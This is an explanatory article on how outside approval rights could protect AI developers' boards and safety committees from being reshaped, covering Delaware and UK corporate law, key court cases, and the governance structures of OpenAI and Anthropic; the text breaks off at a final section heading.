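# Outside approval of changes to AI developers' boards and safety committees

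## Who chooses a company's directors, and what would outside approval add?

A board of directors is the group of people with legal authority over a company. The board hires and supervises the chief executive, who runs the business day to day, and keeps the largest decisions for itself. At companies that build advanced AI models, those decisions can include whether to release a model. OpenAI's nonprofit board has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

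The board itself or whoever controls the shareholders' votes usually chooses a company's directors, and can usually replace them. One proposed remedy is outside approval, which lawyers call a consent right. A change to the board or the safety committee would take effect only after a named party outside the board agreed to it. What this would add depends on how the directors are chosen.

### The board and its rulebooks

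Most large companies in the United States incorporate in Delaware, as Anthropic notes in an account of its own governance, so this section uses the terms of Delaware law. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. The board decides by a majority vote of the directors present, unless the company's own documents require a larger share. Normally, more than half of all directors must be present for the vote to count.

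A board committee consists of one or more directors to whom the board delegates some of its authority. A Delaware committee can do almost anything the full board can, except change the bylaws or act on most matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. But in *Beyond the Board*, a review of nonprofit governance law, KKimon (2019) stresses that handing work to a committee "remains a delegation" and leaves the directors with general responsibility for oversight.

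A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document it files with the state. It gives the company's name, purposes and classes of shares, and under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter it may also define and limit the powers of directors and shareholders. If the company has shareholders, the Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter requires the directors to propose an amendment and the shareholders to vote for it, except for some minor changes such as a new company name.

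The bylaws rank below the charter and must not contradict it. They normally set the number of directors or how that number is decided. Shareholders can amend the bylaws, and the charter may give directors the same power. Directors with that power can often delete a safeguard in the bylaws at their next meeting, without anyone else's approval.

### Three ways to choose directors

In an ordinary company, the shareholders choose the directors. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter provides for a yearly election, normally with one vote per share, and by default the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove a director before the term ends, with or without a reason. The main exception is a company with a staggered board, where only some of the seats (typically a third) are up for election each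 year. Its shareholders need a cause, such as misconduct, to remove a director, unless the charter provides otherwise. Between elections, the remaining directors can usually fill empty seats themselves, including seats they have just created.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Despite the name, the public has very little control over the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the ordinary election rules still apply, and directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the stated benefit. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if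 that is less. Even then, a director has met the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

The PBC form lets directors weigh safety against profit, but it gives nobody new a vote on who the directors are. Anthropic, itself a PBC, has acknowledged that the form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". To fill that gap, it designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees with power to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors.

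A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors. Most nonprofits have a self-perpetuating board, in which the sitting directors elect their successors and re-elect themselves. KKimon cites a 2015 survey by BoardSource, an organisation that studies nonprofit boards, in which 70% of charities had one. The figure is old, but nothing suggests the practice has become rare. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* explains that state laws generally do not stop directors from voting for themselves.

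Some nonprofits instead have members, a term the American Bar Association uses for people or organisations with power to elect directors. Others name a designator, an outside person or body with the right to choose and remove one or more directors and, by default, no other power. Without members or designators, nobody outside the board votes on who sits on it. The directors of a Delaware nonprofit can also amend its charter on their own, unless the charter requires the members' approval.

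The effect of outside approval would therefore depend on who already chooses the directors. Shareholders of an ordinary company can already vote out a director whom the board has installed, so a consent right would add a check before the appointment takes effect. On a self-perpetuating board, it might be the only outside vote.

### One board, five strengths of influence

An imaginary AI developer has five directors, A to E. Its policy is to release a model only if the board's safety committee agrees. The committee's members are C, D and E. A and B are executives, and the committee's terms exclude executives. The bylaws let the board decide how many seats it has and fill any new ones.

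The safety committee votes on whether to release a new model. C votes for release, D and E vote against, and the release is blocked. But A, B and C hold a majority on the full board. They vote three to two to enlarge the board from five seats to seven, give the new seats to F and G, and put both on the safety committee. The committee now has five members and approves the release three to two.

Nobody has broken the policy. The committee still exists with the same powers, and it has agreed to the model. But a safety commitment enforced by a board is only as durable as the board's membership, which is the problem outside approval is supposed to address. Shareholders with enough votes could get the same result more slowly by declining to re-elect D and E.

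There are five ways an outside body, here called the Council, could have a say over enlargements of the board. They run roughly from weakest to strongest.

Under a notice requirement, the company must tell the Council thirty days before the vote. The Council can write to the directors, alert shareholders or, if it is free to speak, go to the press, and any of these might change C's mind. But the vote is valid even if the Council objects. If C is not persuaded, A, B and C vote as planned on the thirty-first day. Because the company gave the promised notice, the Council has no breach to take to court.

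Rights to notice without a veto are fairly common. Under the Delaware Code, anyone who asks a Delaware court to appoint a custodian for a deadlocked charity must send the state's attorney general a copy of the application within a week, but the attorney general doesn't get a veto. Anthropic's Trust has a right to notice of certain major company actions under what Anthropic calls "protective provisions", although in venture capital that term normally means a power to block, as defined in Startup Company Lawyer's *What are protective provisions* (2007).

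Under *consultation*, the directors must ask for the Council's view and consider it before they vote. This gives the Council a hearing, and perhaps creates a written record that would embarrass the directors if the release went badly. At Anthropic, a similar duty applies in the other direction. The company's trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before choosing new trustees, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design. In the invented case, A, B and C listen to the Council, and the vote is still three to two.

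A consent requirement changes the result. The enlargement has no effect until the Council agrees, so if the Council refuses, F and G never take their seats and the committee's refusal stands. Investors in start-ups often hold similar rights through preferred stock, a class of shares with special terms. A 2021 charter on CapEdge, a site that republishes company filings, requires such consent for any increase or decrease in the number of directors. Charter wording on CapEdge also makes an act without the investors' consent "null and void ab initio", meaning void from the start.

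However, a veto can only block changes. If D resigns, the Council cannot fill the empty seat. A veto also cannot remove sitting directors who are themselves the danger.

Under *appointment*, the Council chooses some of the directors itself. According to KKimon, drafters must distinguish precisely between a right to vote on what the board proposes and an independent right to act in the board's place. If the Council chooses two of the five directors, they can take part in the board's discussions but may still be outvoted three to two, whereas if it chooses three, they hold a majority.

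Two things weaken the appointment right in practice. First, directors owe loyalty to the organisation, not to whoever appointed them, as Nonprofit Law Blog notes of directors chosen by designators, so a Council appointee may in good conscience vote for the release. Second, the board can dilute the appointees' votes by enlarging itself, so that two seats out of five become two out of seven. To keep its value, an appointment right therefore needs a fixed board size or a consent right over changes to that size.

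The Council can remove a director before the term ends, so it keeps some influence over its appointees after appointing them. Where a company's charter lets one class of shares elect a director, the Delaware Code by default gives that same class the vote on removing the director without cause. The power to remove is of limited use without the power to appoint. The Council could dismiss C, but A, B, D and E, who split evenly, would then have to agree on a successor. Even a body with both powers can act only through the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* makes this point about Anthropic, whose Trust can elect and remove directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

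The order is approximate, since a veto over every change to a board may well be worth more than the right to fill one of five seats.

### Which changes a rule might cover

Whatever its strength, the Council's right has to attach to particular changes. The candidates are:

- appointing a director, whether to a vacancy or to a newly created directorship
- removing a director before the term ends
- changing the number of seats
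- changing a committee's members
- changing a committee's powers, which includes abolishing it

Gaps in the list are easy to exploit. Suppose the Council's consent is needed only to change the number of seats. A, B and C can keep the board at five and remove D and E from the safety committee, leaving C as its only member, which Delaware law allows. If the rule also covers the committee's membership, A, B and C can rewrite the committee's terms so that it advises on releases instead of deciding them.

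Somebody will also have the power to amend the rule itself. Investors' lawyers have dealt with this problem before. Under the wording on CapEdge, the company may not do the listed things "either directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise".

### Who approves the approver?

The opposite worry, that the approver could abuse its power, deserves equal weight. Whoever approves a company's directors has power over the company, so someone has to hold the approver to account. The Council could refuse every candidate until the company proposed the Council's friends, or trade its consent for favours unrelated to safety.

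A Delaware case about Moelis & Company, an investment bank, shows how extensive such rights can be. According to Justia's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, a contract gave the chief executive, Ken Moelis, the right to approve board decisions in advance, select a majority of the directors and determine the composition of any committee. The trial court concluded in 2024 that a board under such constraints "is not really a board", as quoted in Cadwalader's *West Palm Beach Firefighters Pension Fund v Moelis Co*. The defendants argued that Moelis could only block decisions, not make them, but the court was not persuaded. Whether or not the ruling is still good law, the danger it describes is real, because enough vetoes held by one person amount to control.

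One outside check can also weaken another. The Trust's power over Anthropic's board makes the company a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which, The Standard reports, exempts it from the usual requirement to have an independent nominating committee.

The Council's members might choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. This would recreate the problem of a self-perpetuating board one level up. Morley and colleagues point to some counterweights in Anthropic's case. The trustees serve one-year terms, and the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders have a right to enforce the trust.

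The law alone may not provide much accountability. In American nonprofit law, KKimon explains, members who vote on matters the board puts to them ordinarily take on no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in another's interest), while members who take over the board's powers also take on its duties. Some legal authority supports treating a sole member more strictly. Still, by that logic, a consent right can give its holder considerable power with little responsibility, unless the document that creates the right adds some.

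Proposals differ on who the outside party should be. Shareholders are the most natural candidates, since they already elect directors in most companies and could also vote on enlarging the board or changing its committees. A public regulator could vet new directors, or other changes, before they take effect. A trust or foundation, which is a private body with a written purpose, might hold its power through a special class of shares. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's Trust both already have power to choose directors. Delaware law does not obviously prevent a charter from naming any of these parties. Under the Delaware Code, most charter provisions may depend on outside facts, including "a determination or action by any person or body".

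## Can a board enlarge itself and fill the new seats alone?

The board of a typical Delaware company can enlarge itself and fill the new seats alone. Under the Delaware Code, creating a seat and filling it are separate acts. The sitting directors can create a seat only if the company's documents allow it, which they commonly do. The directors can then fill the seat unless the documents give that power to someone else. Anyone who wants to stop a board from doing this has to put a restriction in writing beforehand or ask a court to intervene afterwards.

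### Creating the seat and filling it

Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code leaves the number of directors to the bylaws unless the charter fixes it. Many companies' bylaws let the board set the number by resolution, so three directors on a board of five can enlarge it without any amendment. If the bylaws specify a number, the directors can change it only if the charter lets them amend the bylaws. Under section 109, shareholders keep their own power over the bylaws even if the charter gives directors that power too.

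Because directors and shareholders share the power to amend bylaws, the directors could try to repeal a shareholder-adopted bylaw that fixes the board at five. The statute expressly protects shareholder-adopted bylaws that set the vote needed to elect a director, but it has no matching protection for bylaws on board size. A fixed number is safer in the charter, because section 141(b) then requires a charter amendment to change it.

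Under Section 223 of the Delaware Code, a majority of the directors in office can fill a vacancy or a newly created directorship, even if they are too few for a quorum, and a sole remaining director can do it alone. If the charter entitles a class of shares to elect certain directors, only directors elected by that class can fill its empty seats. The charter or the bylaws can change either rule. Directors who can amend the bylaws might therefore try to give the whole board the power to fill a class's seats, unless the charter prohibits it.

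On an ordinary board, directors appointed to new seats serve until the next annual election. On a staggered board, they serve until their group of seats is up for election, which could be nearly three years away if the board puts the new seats in the group that shareholders elected most recently.

Shareholders who object can try to remove the newcomers, and a holder of most of the votes can remove them within days. Section 228 lets shareholders act by signing written consents instead of meeting, unless the charter forbids it. If it does, they need a meeting, and only the board and anyone named in the charter or bylaws can call a special one. Shareholders may therefore have to wait for the annual meeting, which the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, can order if the company has gone thirteen months without one.

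The same court can sometimes order an election to fill new seats. Fox Rothschild's *DGCL Section 223 Petitioning the Court to Fill Vacant Director Positions* calls this "an invaluable remedy". Holders of at least 10% of the relevant voting shares can ask for it when the directors in office make up less than a majority of the board. But the statute measures that majority against the board's size before any increase, so a five-seat board with no vacancies could expand to fifteen seats without giving the court grounds to order an election.

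### How two new seats cancel a majority

Suppose a trust holds a special class of shares in an AI developer with five directors. The charter entitles the trust to elect two of the directors now and three from next year, when one of the other seats passes to it.

The other three directors do not want to lose control. This year they vote three to two to enlarge the board to seven, and they fill both new seats with people who share their views.

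| | Trust's directors | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 | 3 |
| Next year, as the trust expected | 3 | 2 |
| Just after the enlargement | 2 | 5 |
| Next year, after the enlargement | 3 | 4 |

The trust gets its third seat on time, and the company has followed the charter's wording. Even one extra seat would have denied the trust its majority. With three of six seats, the trust's directors could block decisions but not pass any on their own, because a tied vote fails.

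The statute does not prevent this board from enlarging itself and filling the new seats alone. The bylaws let the board set its own size, so the enlargement is valid under section 141(b). If all the shareholders vote together for the new seats, section 223 lets a majority of the five directors fill them. If the ordinary shareholders elect those seats as a separate class, the trust's two directors have no vote on who fills them.

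The trust cannot remove the new directors under section 141(k) either, because its shares carry no vote on those seats. A court can remove a director under section 225, but only after a felony conviction connected with the director's duties or an earlier judgment that the director was disloyal to the company. The court must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm.

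Under Section 225, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether someone's appointment to the board was valid. The trust qualifies because it has shares. A regulator or an independent safety body without shares would not qualify under this section and would need another legal basis for its claim.

### Protecting the majority in advance

If the charter fixes the number of directors at five, the three directors cannot enlarge the board on their own. They have to propose an amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting shares have to adopt it. This leaves the decision to the ordinary shareholders, who may well prefer the three directors' plans to the trust's.

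The trust might hope for a separate vote under section 242(b) of the Delaware Code, which gives a class of shares such a vote on an amendment that would adversely change its "powers, preferences, or special rights". It is doubtful that enlarging the board would do that, because the trust would still elect three directors, even though they would make up a smaller share of the board.

In the 2024 Fox and Snap litigation, the Delaware Supreme Court read the phrase narrowly (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2025). Holders of non-voting shares wanted a class vote on amendments that shielded company officers from some claims for damages. The court refused because the ability to sue belonged to shareholders in general and was not a special right of their class. The trust has a stronger case, since its right to elect directors is special to its class. But it would be unwise to depend on winning that case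 when the charter can require the trust's consent to any change in the number of seats.

Section 242(b) protects that requirement. If a charter requires a larger vote than the statute does, only the same larger vote can repeal that provision. Changes to the section that took effect in August 2026 did not alter this rule. But the rule refers to votes by directors, shareholders, members of nonprofits and holders of other securities with voting power. An outside approver who is none of these would have to rely on the charter's wording, and it is less certain that a court would let that wording block an otherwise valid amendment. Giving the approver a single share with its own class vote largely avoids this problem.

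Another precaution lets the trust fill its own seats. Section 223 does roughly this by default. If one of the trust's directors resigns, the other chooses the replacement, and if both resign, the seats stay empty until the trust votes. This stops the other directors from taking over the trust's seats, but not from creating new seats and filling those. In the example, the trust still ends up with three of seven seats.

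It helps more to define the trust's right as a majority of the authorised seats instead of as three directors. The trust would then have four seats on a board of seven and five on a board of nine, so the other directors would gain nothing by enlarging the board. The word "authorised" matters because it includes empty seats. If a seven-seat board had two vacancies, a majority of the five directors in office would be three, and the trust would be back to three of seven once the others filled the vacancies.

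The formula also needs rules for making seats available to the trust. After the enlargement in the example, the trust has two directors and is due four next year, but the other five may all be in the middle of their terms. The charter has to end terms early or reserve new seats for the trust, and it should limit what the board can do in the meantime. Anthropic's Class T stock raises the same issue.

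A majority of seats also does not guarantee a majority of votes, because under section 141(d) a charter may give some directors more votes than others. Such a provision could let three other directors outvote the trust's four. It could also give the trust's directors a combined majority of the votes, whatever the board's size.

The charter or bylaws can also require more than a simple majority of directors for certain decisions. If enlarging the board needed four votes out of five, the three directors would need the vote of one of the trust's two directors. This rule belongs in the charter, because the three might be able to delete it from the bylaws before voting to enlarge the board.

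### When a court will undo an enlargement

A trust without these precautions can still argue that the directors used a lawful power for an improper purpose. The Delaware Supreme Court established this ground for challenge in *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), after a board moved its annual meeting earlier to cut short a challenger's campaign. Later cases applied it to board seats.

In *Blasius Industries v. Atlas Corporation* (1988), Blasius owned about 9% of Atlas and wanted the company to sell assets, borrow money and pay shareholders a large sum. At the end of December 1987, Blasius asked the other shareholders to consent in writing to enlarging the board from seven seats to fifteen, the most that Atlas's charter allowed, and to electing its eight candidates. The next day Atlas's directors met by telephone, added two seats and filled them. Nine of the possible fifteen seats were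 then taken, so Blasius could win at most six, even if most shareholders supported it.

The judge, Chancellor William Allen, accepted that the directors had acted in good faith and thought the Blasius plan would hurt the company, but he still set the appointments aside. He reasoned that even if directors know better than shareholders how to run a business, they may not stop the shareholders from choosing a new board. A board that acted mainly to thwart a shareholder vote needed a "compelling justification", and believing that shareholders would choose badly did not meet that standard.

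The trust's position is closer to *MM Companies v. Liquid Audio* (2003). Liquid Audio, a digital music company, had a staggered board of five. MM, a shareholder, was campaigning for the two seats due for election in 2002 and for four more it wanted to add. About a month before the meeting, the directors enlarged the board to seven and filled both new seats themselves. Shareholders rejected MM's four extra seats but elected its candidates for the two seats up for election, who then held two of seven seats instead of two of five.

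The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the enlargement because the board's main purpose had been to reduce the influence of directors whom the shareholders were about to elect, and the board had no compelling justification for that. The court ruled this way even though the board had not stopped anyone from voting and MM's two directors would have been in a minority either way.

Courts found the "compelling justification" test hard to apply and had trouble reconciling it with the more flexible test they used for a board's defences against takeovers. In *Coster v. UIP Companies* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court combined the two tests. UIP was a private property company whose two shareholders each held half the shares and could not agree on directors. One of them, Marion Coster, asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, an outsider who takes charge of a deadlocked company. The board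 then sold new shares to a senior executive, which cut her stake from a half to a third and ended the deadlock.

Under *Coster*, a board must show that it faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and did not act from selfish motives. Its response must also have been reasonable in relation to the threat, and must not have coerced the shareholders or shut them out. UIP's board met this test because the company could have lost contracts that brought in much of its revenue if a custodian had been appointed, and because it had long planned to give the executive a stake. A board can therefore interfere with a shareholder's voting power if it has a good enough reason.

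The trust in the example would have a respectable case, because the three directors enlarged the board shortly before they were due to lose control, and *Liquid Audio* shows that dilution alone can be improper. The directors' best reply would be that the board had a genuine need for the new members, such as for their expertise in cybersecurity, with minutes showing that the search began before anyone was thinking about the trust's third seat.

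Timing would also matter. If the directors had enlarged the board years earlier, when no contest or change of control was expected, a court would probably have applied the business judgment rule. Under this rule, judges presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith and in the company's interest, so they let most enlargements stand.

All of these cases protect shareholders' votes, which limits their use for AI safety. A self-perpetuating nonprofit board has no outside voters to protect. In the earlier example of directors A, B and C, who enlarged a board to override its safety committee, no election was pending and the shareholders kept all their votes. Someone might claim that those directors breached their duty of loyalty or care, but *Blasius* would be of little help.

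Courts also act after a board has enlarged itself. The ruling that undid Atlas's enlargement came nearly seven months later, and the final decision on Liquid Audio's came more than four months later. A judge can still unseat a director after that long, but a model that the enlarged board released in the meantime would already be in use.

### Approval rights by contract

Venture investors generally prefer not to depend on judges. The National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body, publishes a model charter that many start-ups adapt. The charter includes the kind of veto over board size described earlier and extends it to changes in the number of votes each director has. In a companion agreement, the main shareholders promise to vote their shares to keep the board at an agreed size.

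The statute broadly permits a veto like this in a charter. It was much less clear whether a company could grant one by ordinary contract, which was the issue in the Moelis case.

Ken Moelis, his affiliates and his investment bank signed their contract one day before the bank's shares began trading. According to the Court of Chancery's opinion, he had the right to approve eighteen categories of action in advance. The bank promised to keep the board to at most eleven seats. The board had to nominate the candidates he named for a majority of those seats, recommend them to shareholders and replace any who left with someone else he chose. His nominees had to hold the same share of seats on every committee as on the full board.

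In February 2024, Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery struck down the eighteen consent requirements taken together. He also struck down the cap on seats, the duty to recommend Moelis's candidates, the promise about vacancies and the rule for committees. But he upheld Moelis's right to name candidates and the company's promises to nominate them and make reasonable efforts to get them elected.

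Laster's reason was section 141(a), under which the board manages the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and a contract is neither. The company objected that every contract restricts a board, as when a lender forbids dividends. Laster thought judges could tell a loan agreement from an open-ended deal with the founder about who governs the company.

He added that Moelis could have had most of what he wanted by putting it in the charter or in the terms of preferred shares. On this view, the main defect was using the wrong kind of document. But Laster was also wary of extensive vetoes themselves, and quoted the law professor Stephen Bainbridge's remark that "the power to review is the power to decide". The remark applies equally to a founder and to an outside safety body with a long enough list of vetoes.

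Delaware's legislature responded within months. Under section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024, a company may make governance contracts with current or prospective shareholders despite section 141(a). It can agree not to take specified actions without the consent of named persons or bodies. The board decides what the company should receive in return, which according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* can be as little as a shareholder doing something or refraining from it. The contract cannot contradict the charter or include a term that would be unlawful in a charter. Directors still owe their usual duties when they decide whether to sign.

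The contract must be with a shareholder or someone about to become one, but the body whose consent it requires apparently does not have to be either. A developer could therefore promise an investor not to enlarge its board without the approval of an independent safety organisation. But the promise would be made to the investor, so the safety organisation might be unable to enforce it, and the investor might agree to cancel it in exchange for better terms.

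A veto in the charter is also stronger than one in a contract because an act that breaches the charter can generally be set aside as invalid. Breach of a contract gives the other party a claim, which may lead to a court order or only to damages.

The Moelis appeal did not settle whether Laster was right. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed his decision because the pension fund had waited roughly nine years to sue. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, identify the ground as laches, a rule against unreasonable delay. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not rule on the validity of the contract's terms or the substance of section 122(18). The new section did not apply to the case anyway, because the legislature had exempted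 pending lawsuits.

The delay mattered because the court treated the terms as voidable instead of void. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* explains that a company cannot apply a void contract at all, while a voidable one can operate until somebody challenges it. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) describes the test as whether the company had any lawful way to reach the same result. It did, because it could have put the terms in its charter.

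For new contracts, section 122(18) now settles most of the question that the appeal left open. But companies can also move their legal home out of Delaware. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) places the ruling in the dispute over these moves, known as "DExit". An approval right that depends on Delaware law should therefore cover such a move as well as amendments and mergers.

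In a later case, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026), the founders of an insurance business and its other early owners had a 2018 contract that required their approval for "any change in the size of the Board of Directors", among other things. This veto would last as long as they owned at least 10% of the shares, so they kept it even after selling enough to lose their majority of the votes. In September 2022 the company made the founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer, the share price fell by more than 21% in a day, and a shareholder sued over the contract.

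Under a settlement Laster approved in June 2026, the early owners still have a veto over board size, but the board may override it if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require this. Lawyers call this exception a fiduciary out. The board must normally give the owners notice and a hearing first. Laster noted that the owners could still go to court over whether the board's decision was reasonable, so the directors did not fully regain their usual freedom.

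A fiduciary out would be a large concession in a safety rule. Directors who sincerely believed they had a duty to release a model could use it to override a refusal in the kind of case the veto exists for. Without one, the directors may be unable to overrule an approver who acts unreasonably, even though they remain responsible for the company.

### The rules in the United Kingdom

British law has a similar default but makes it easier for shareholders to reverse an appointment. A UK company has a standard constitution, called the model articles, unless it adopts another. The model articles let either the directors or the shareholders appoint a new director and set no maximum number, so the directors can enlarge the board by appointing people to it. In a public company, anyone the board has appointed must stand for election at the next annual general meeting.

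Under section 168 of the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can remove any director by ordinary resolution, which takes more than half of the votes cast. They can do this even if the board is staggered or the company has agreed otherwise with the director. The proposer must normally give the company 28 days' notice, and the director has a right to respond.

This power has a well-known loophole, which is to give directors extra votes. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), three siblings held equal shares in a family company whose articles tripled a director's votes on any resolution to remove that director. Two of them voted to remove their brother and lost by 300 votes to 200. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the arrangement under the equivalent section of an earlier Act. A trust could use weighted votes to protect the directors it had chosen.

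The directors of a British company need shareholder approval to amend its articles, normally three-quarters of the votes cast. A cap on the number of directors can therefore be harder to remove from the articles than from a Delaware charter, where an amendment usually needs only the board's proposal and a simple majority of the voting shares.

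## Who must approve board changes at OpenAI?

No one outside OpenAI's own boards has to approve a new director. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation's board picks its own members. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, have a right to advance notice of some structural changes, but these probably don't include the appointment of a new director.

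### The board crisis of November 2023

At the start of 2023, nine people sat on the board of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit now known as the Foundation, which then controlled the whole enterprise. The investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left during the year, and nobody replaced them. Three of the remaining six were insiders: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

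On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four votes were enough because the board had only six members. In January it had nine, and four votes would have been one short of a majority if everyone had voted, so the empty seats may well have made the decision possible. Sutskever suggested this in a 2025 deposition for OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

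The board's decision to remove Altman lasted five days. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on the board and no vote on its members, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Late on 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive and to hand over to a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat.

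No outsider formally approved these changes. The directors in office removed two colleagues from their posts and then accepted their own replacements. The staff and Microsoft had something close to a veto in practice, because OpenAI could not have carried on without them, but they used it only after the vote. Neither had any duty to the nonprofit's purpose.

A formal approver would have changed events, though not obviously for the better. If removing a director had required outside consent, the approver could have kept Altman on the board, but not as chief executive. It could also have refused the replacement directors if appointments had required its consent, leaving the old board in place until someone found others. Even a three-week notice period would have lasted about four times as long as the crisis did.

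The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety. It noted that the old directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors who received it owed their seats to the deal that had brought Altman back, so the summary is weak evidence about who was right.

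The board also grew from three seats to seven when it released the summary. Altman returned as a director, and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of Instacart. Three sitting directors had thus chosen a majority of the new board. The board later added more members, including Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor and BlackRock executive, in January 2025 (Xinhua, *Adebayo Ogunlesi joins OpenAI's Board of Directors*, 2025).

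Some critics thought that nonprofit control had become a formality by then. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI's combined organisations had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, whatever the nonprofit formally controlled.

### Class N stock

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have kept only the powers of a minority shareholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from the coalition Not For Private Gain. The statement carries the names of a former OpenAI employee and of lawyers and advocates from two AI safety groups. After pressure from the attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

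Two documents set out the conditions on which the attorneys general agreed not to object: the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, and a Statement of No Objection from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The Delaware Department of Justice summarised the statement's main terms in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

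Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, the Foundation's board has "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds Class N common stock. This power does not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had 26% of the equity, Microsoft had roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

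Class N stock also prevents the company's directors from enlarging the board to outnumber the Foundation's choices, as directors did to the trust's choices in the earlier example. If the board created two seats, the Foundation would fill both. By default, Delaware law would also let the sitting directors fill them, so it matters that the Foundation's right is "sole", and the company's charter and bylaws need to be consistent with that.

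The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can do certain things that might weaken this control. Paragraph 7 of the memorandum lists six:

- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of its charter that states its mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that can vote in the election of directors, or give existing shares that vote, with an exception for some Class B stock
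- change the charter or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately

This is the kind of consent right that venture investors negotiate, and the reference to mergers closes a well-known loophole. The list omits the number of seats on the company's board, probably because adding seats does the Foundation little harm while it appoints every director.

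The Foundation can also give up its Class N stock. Paragraph 2 leaves that decision to the Foundation's board.

### Who can remove the company's directors

The Foundation is not the only body that can remove a company director. The memorandum gives it the "sole" power to appoint directors but lists the power to remove them separately, without the word "sole". JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* both mistakenly described the Foundation's power to remove directors as exclusive.

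Not For Private Gain found that Article V of OpenAI's charter also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders outside the class that elects directors cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Under Delaware's default rule, only the class that elects a director could remove that director without cause, so the charter gives ordinary shareholders a power they would normally lack.

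The other shareholders would find this power hard to use. If every share carries one vote and holdings are unchanged since October 2025, they have 74% of the votes. Two-thirds of all votes is about 67%, so holders of nine-tenths of their shares would have to act together against a director whom the Foundation supports. Without Microsoft, they would have at most 47%. But this protection for the Foundation's choice weakens as the company issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

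With nine directors on the company's board, shareholders could remove three in a year. The Foundation would choose their successors and could pick people with the same views. Still, shareholders are more likely to remove a director who puts the mission ahead of revenue than one who does the reverse. Not For Private Gain raised concerns about this pressure on directors and argued that any shareholder power to remove them weakened the Foundation's control.

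The charter thus gives shareholders a limited check on directors after they have taken office. It does not give them a say beforehand.

### What the attorneys general must be told

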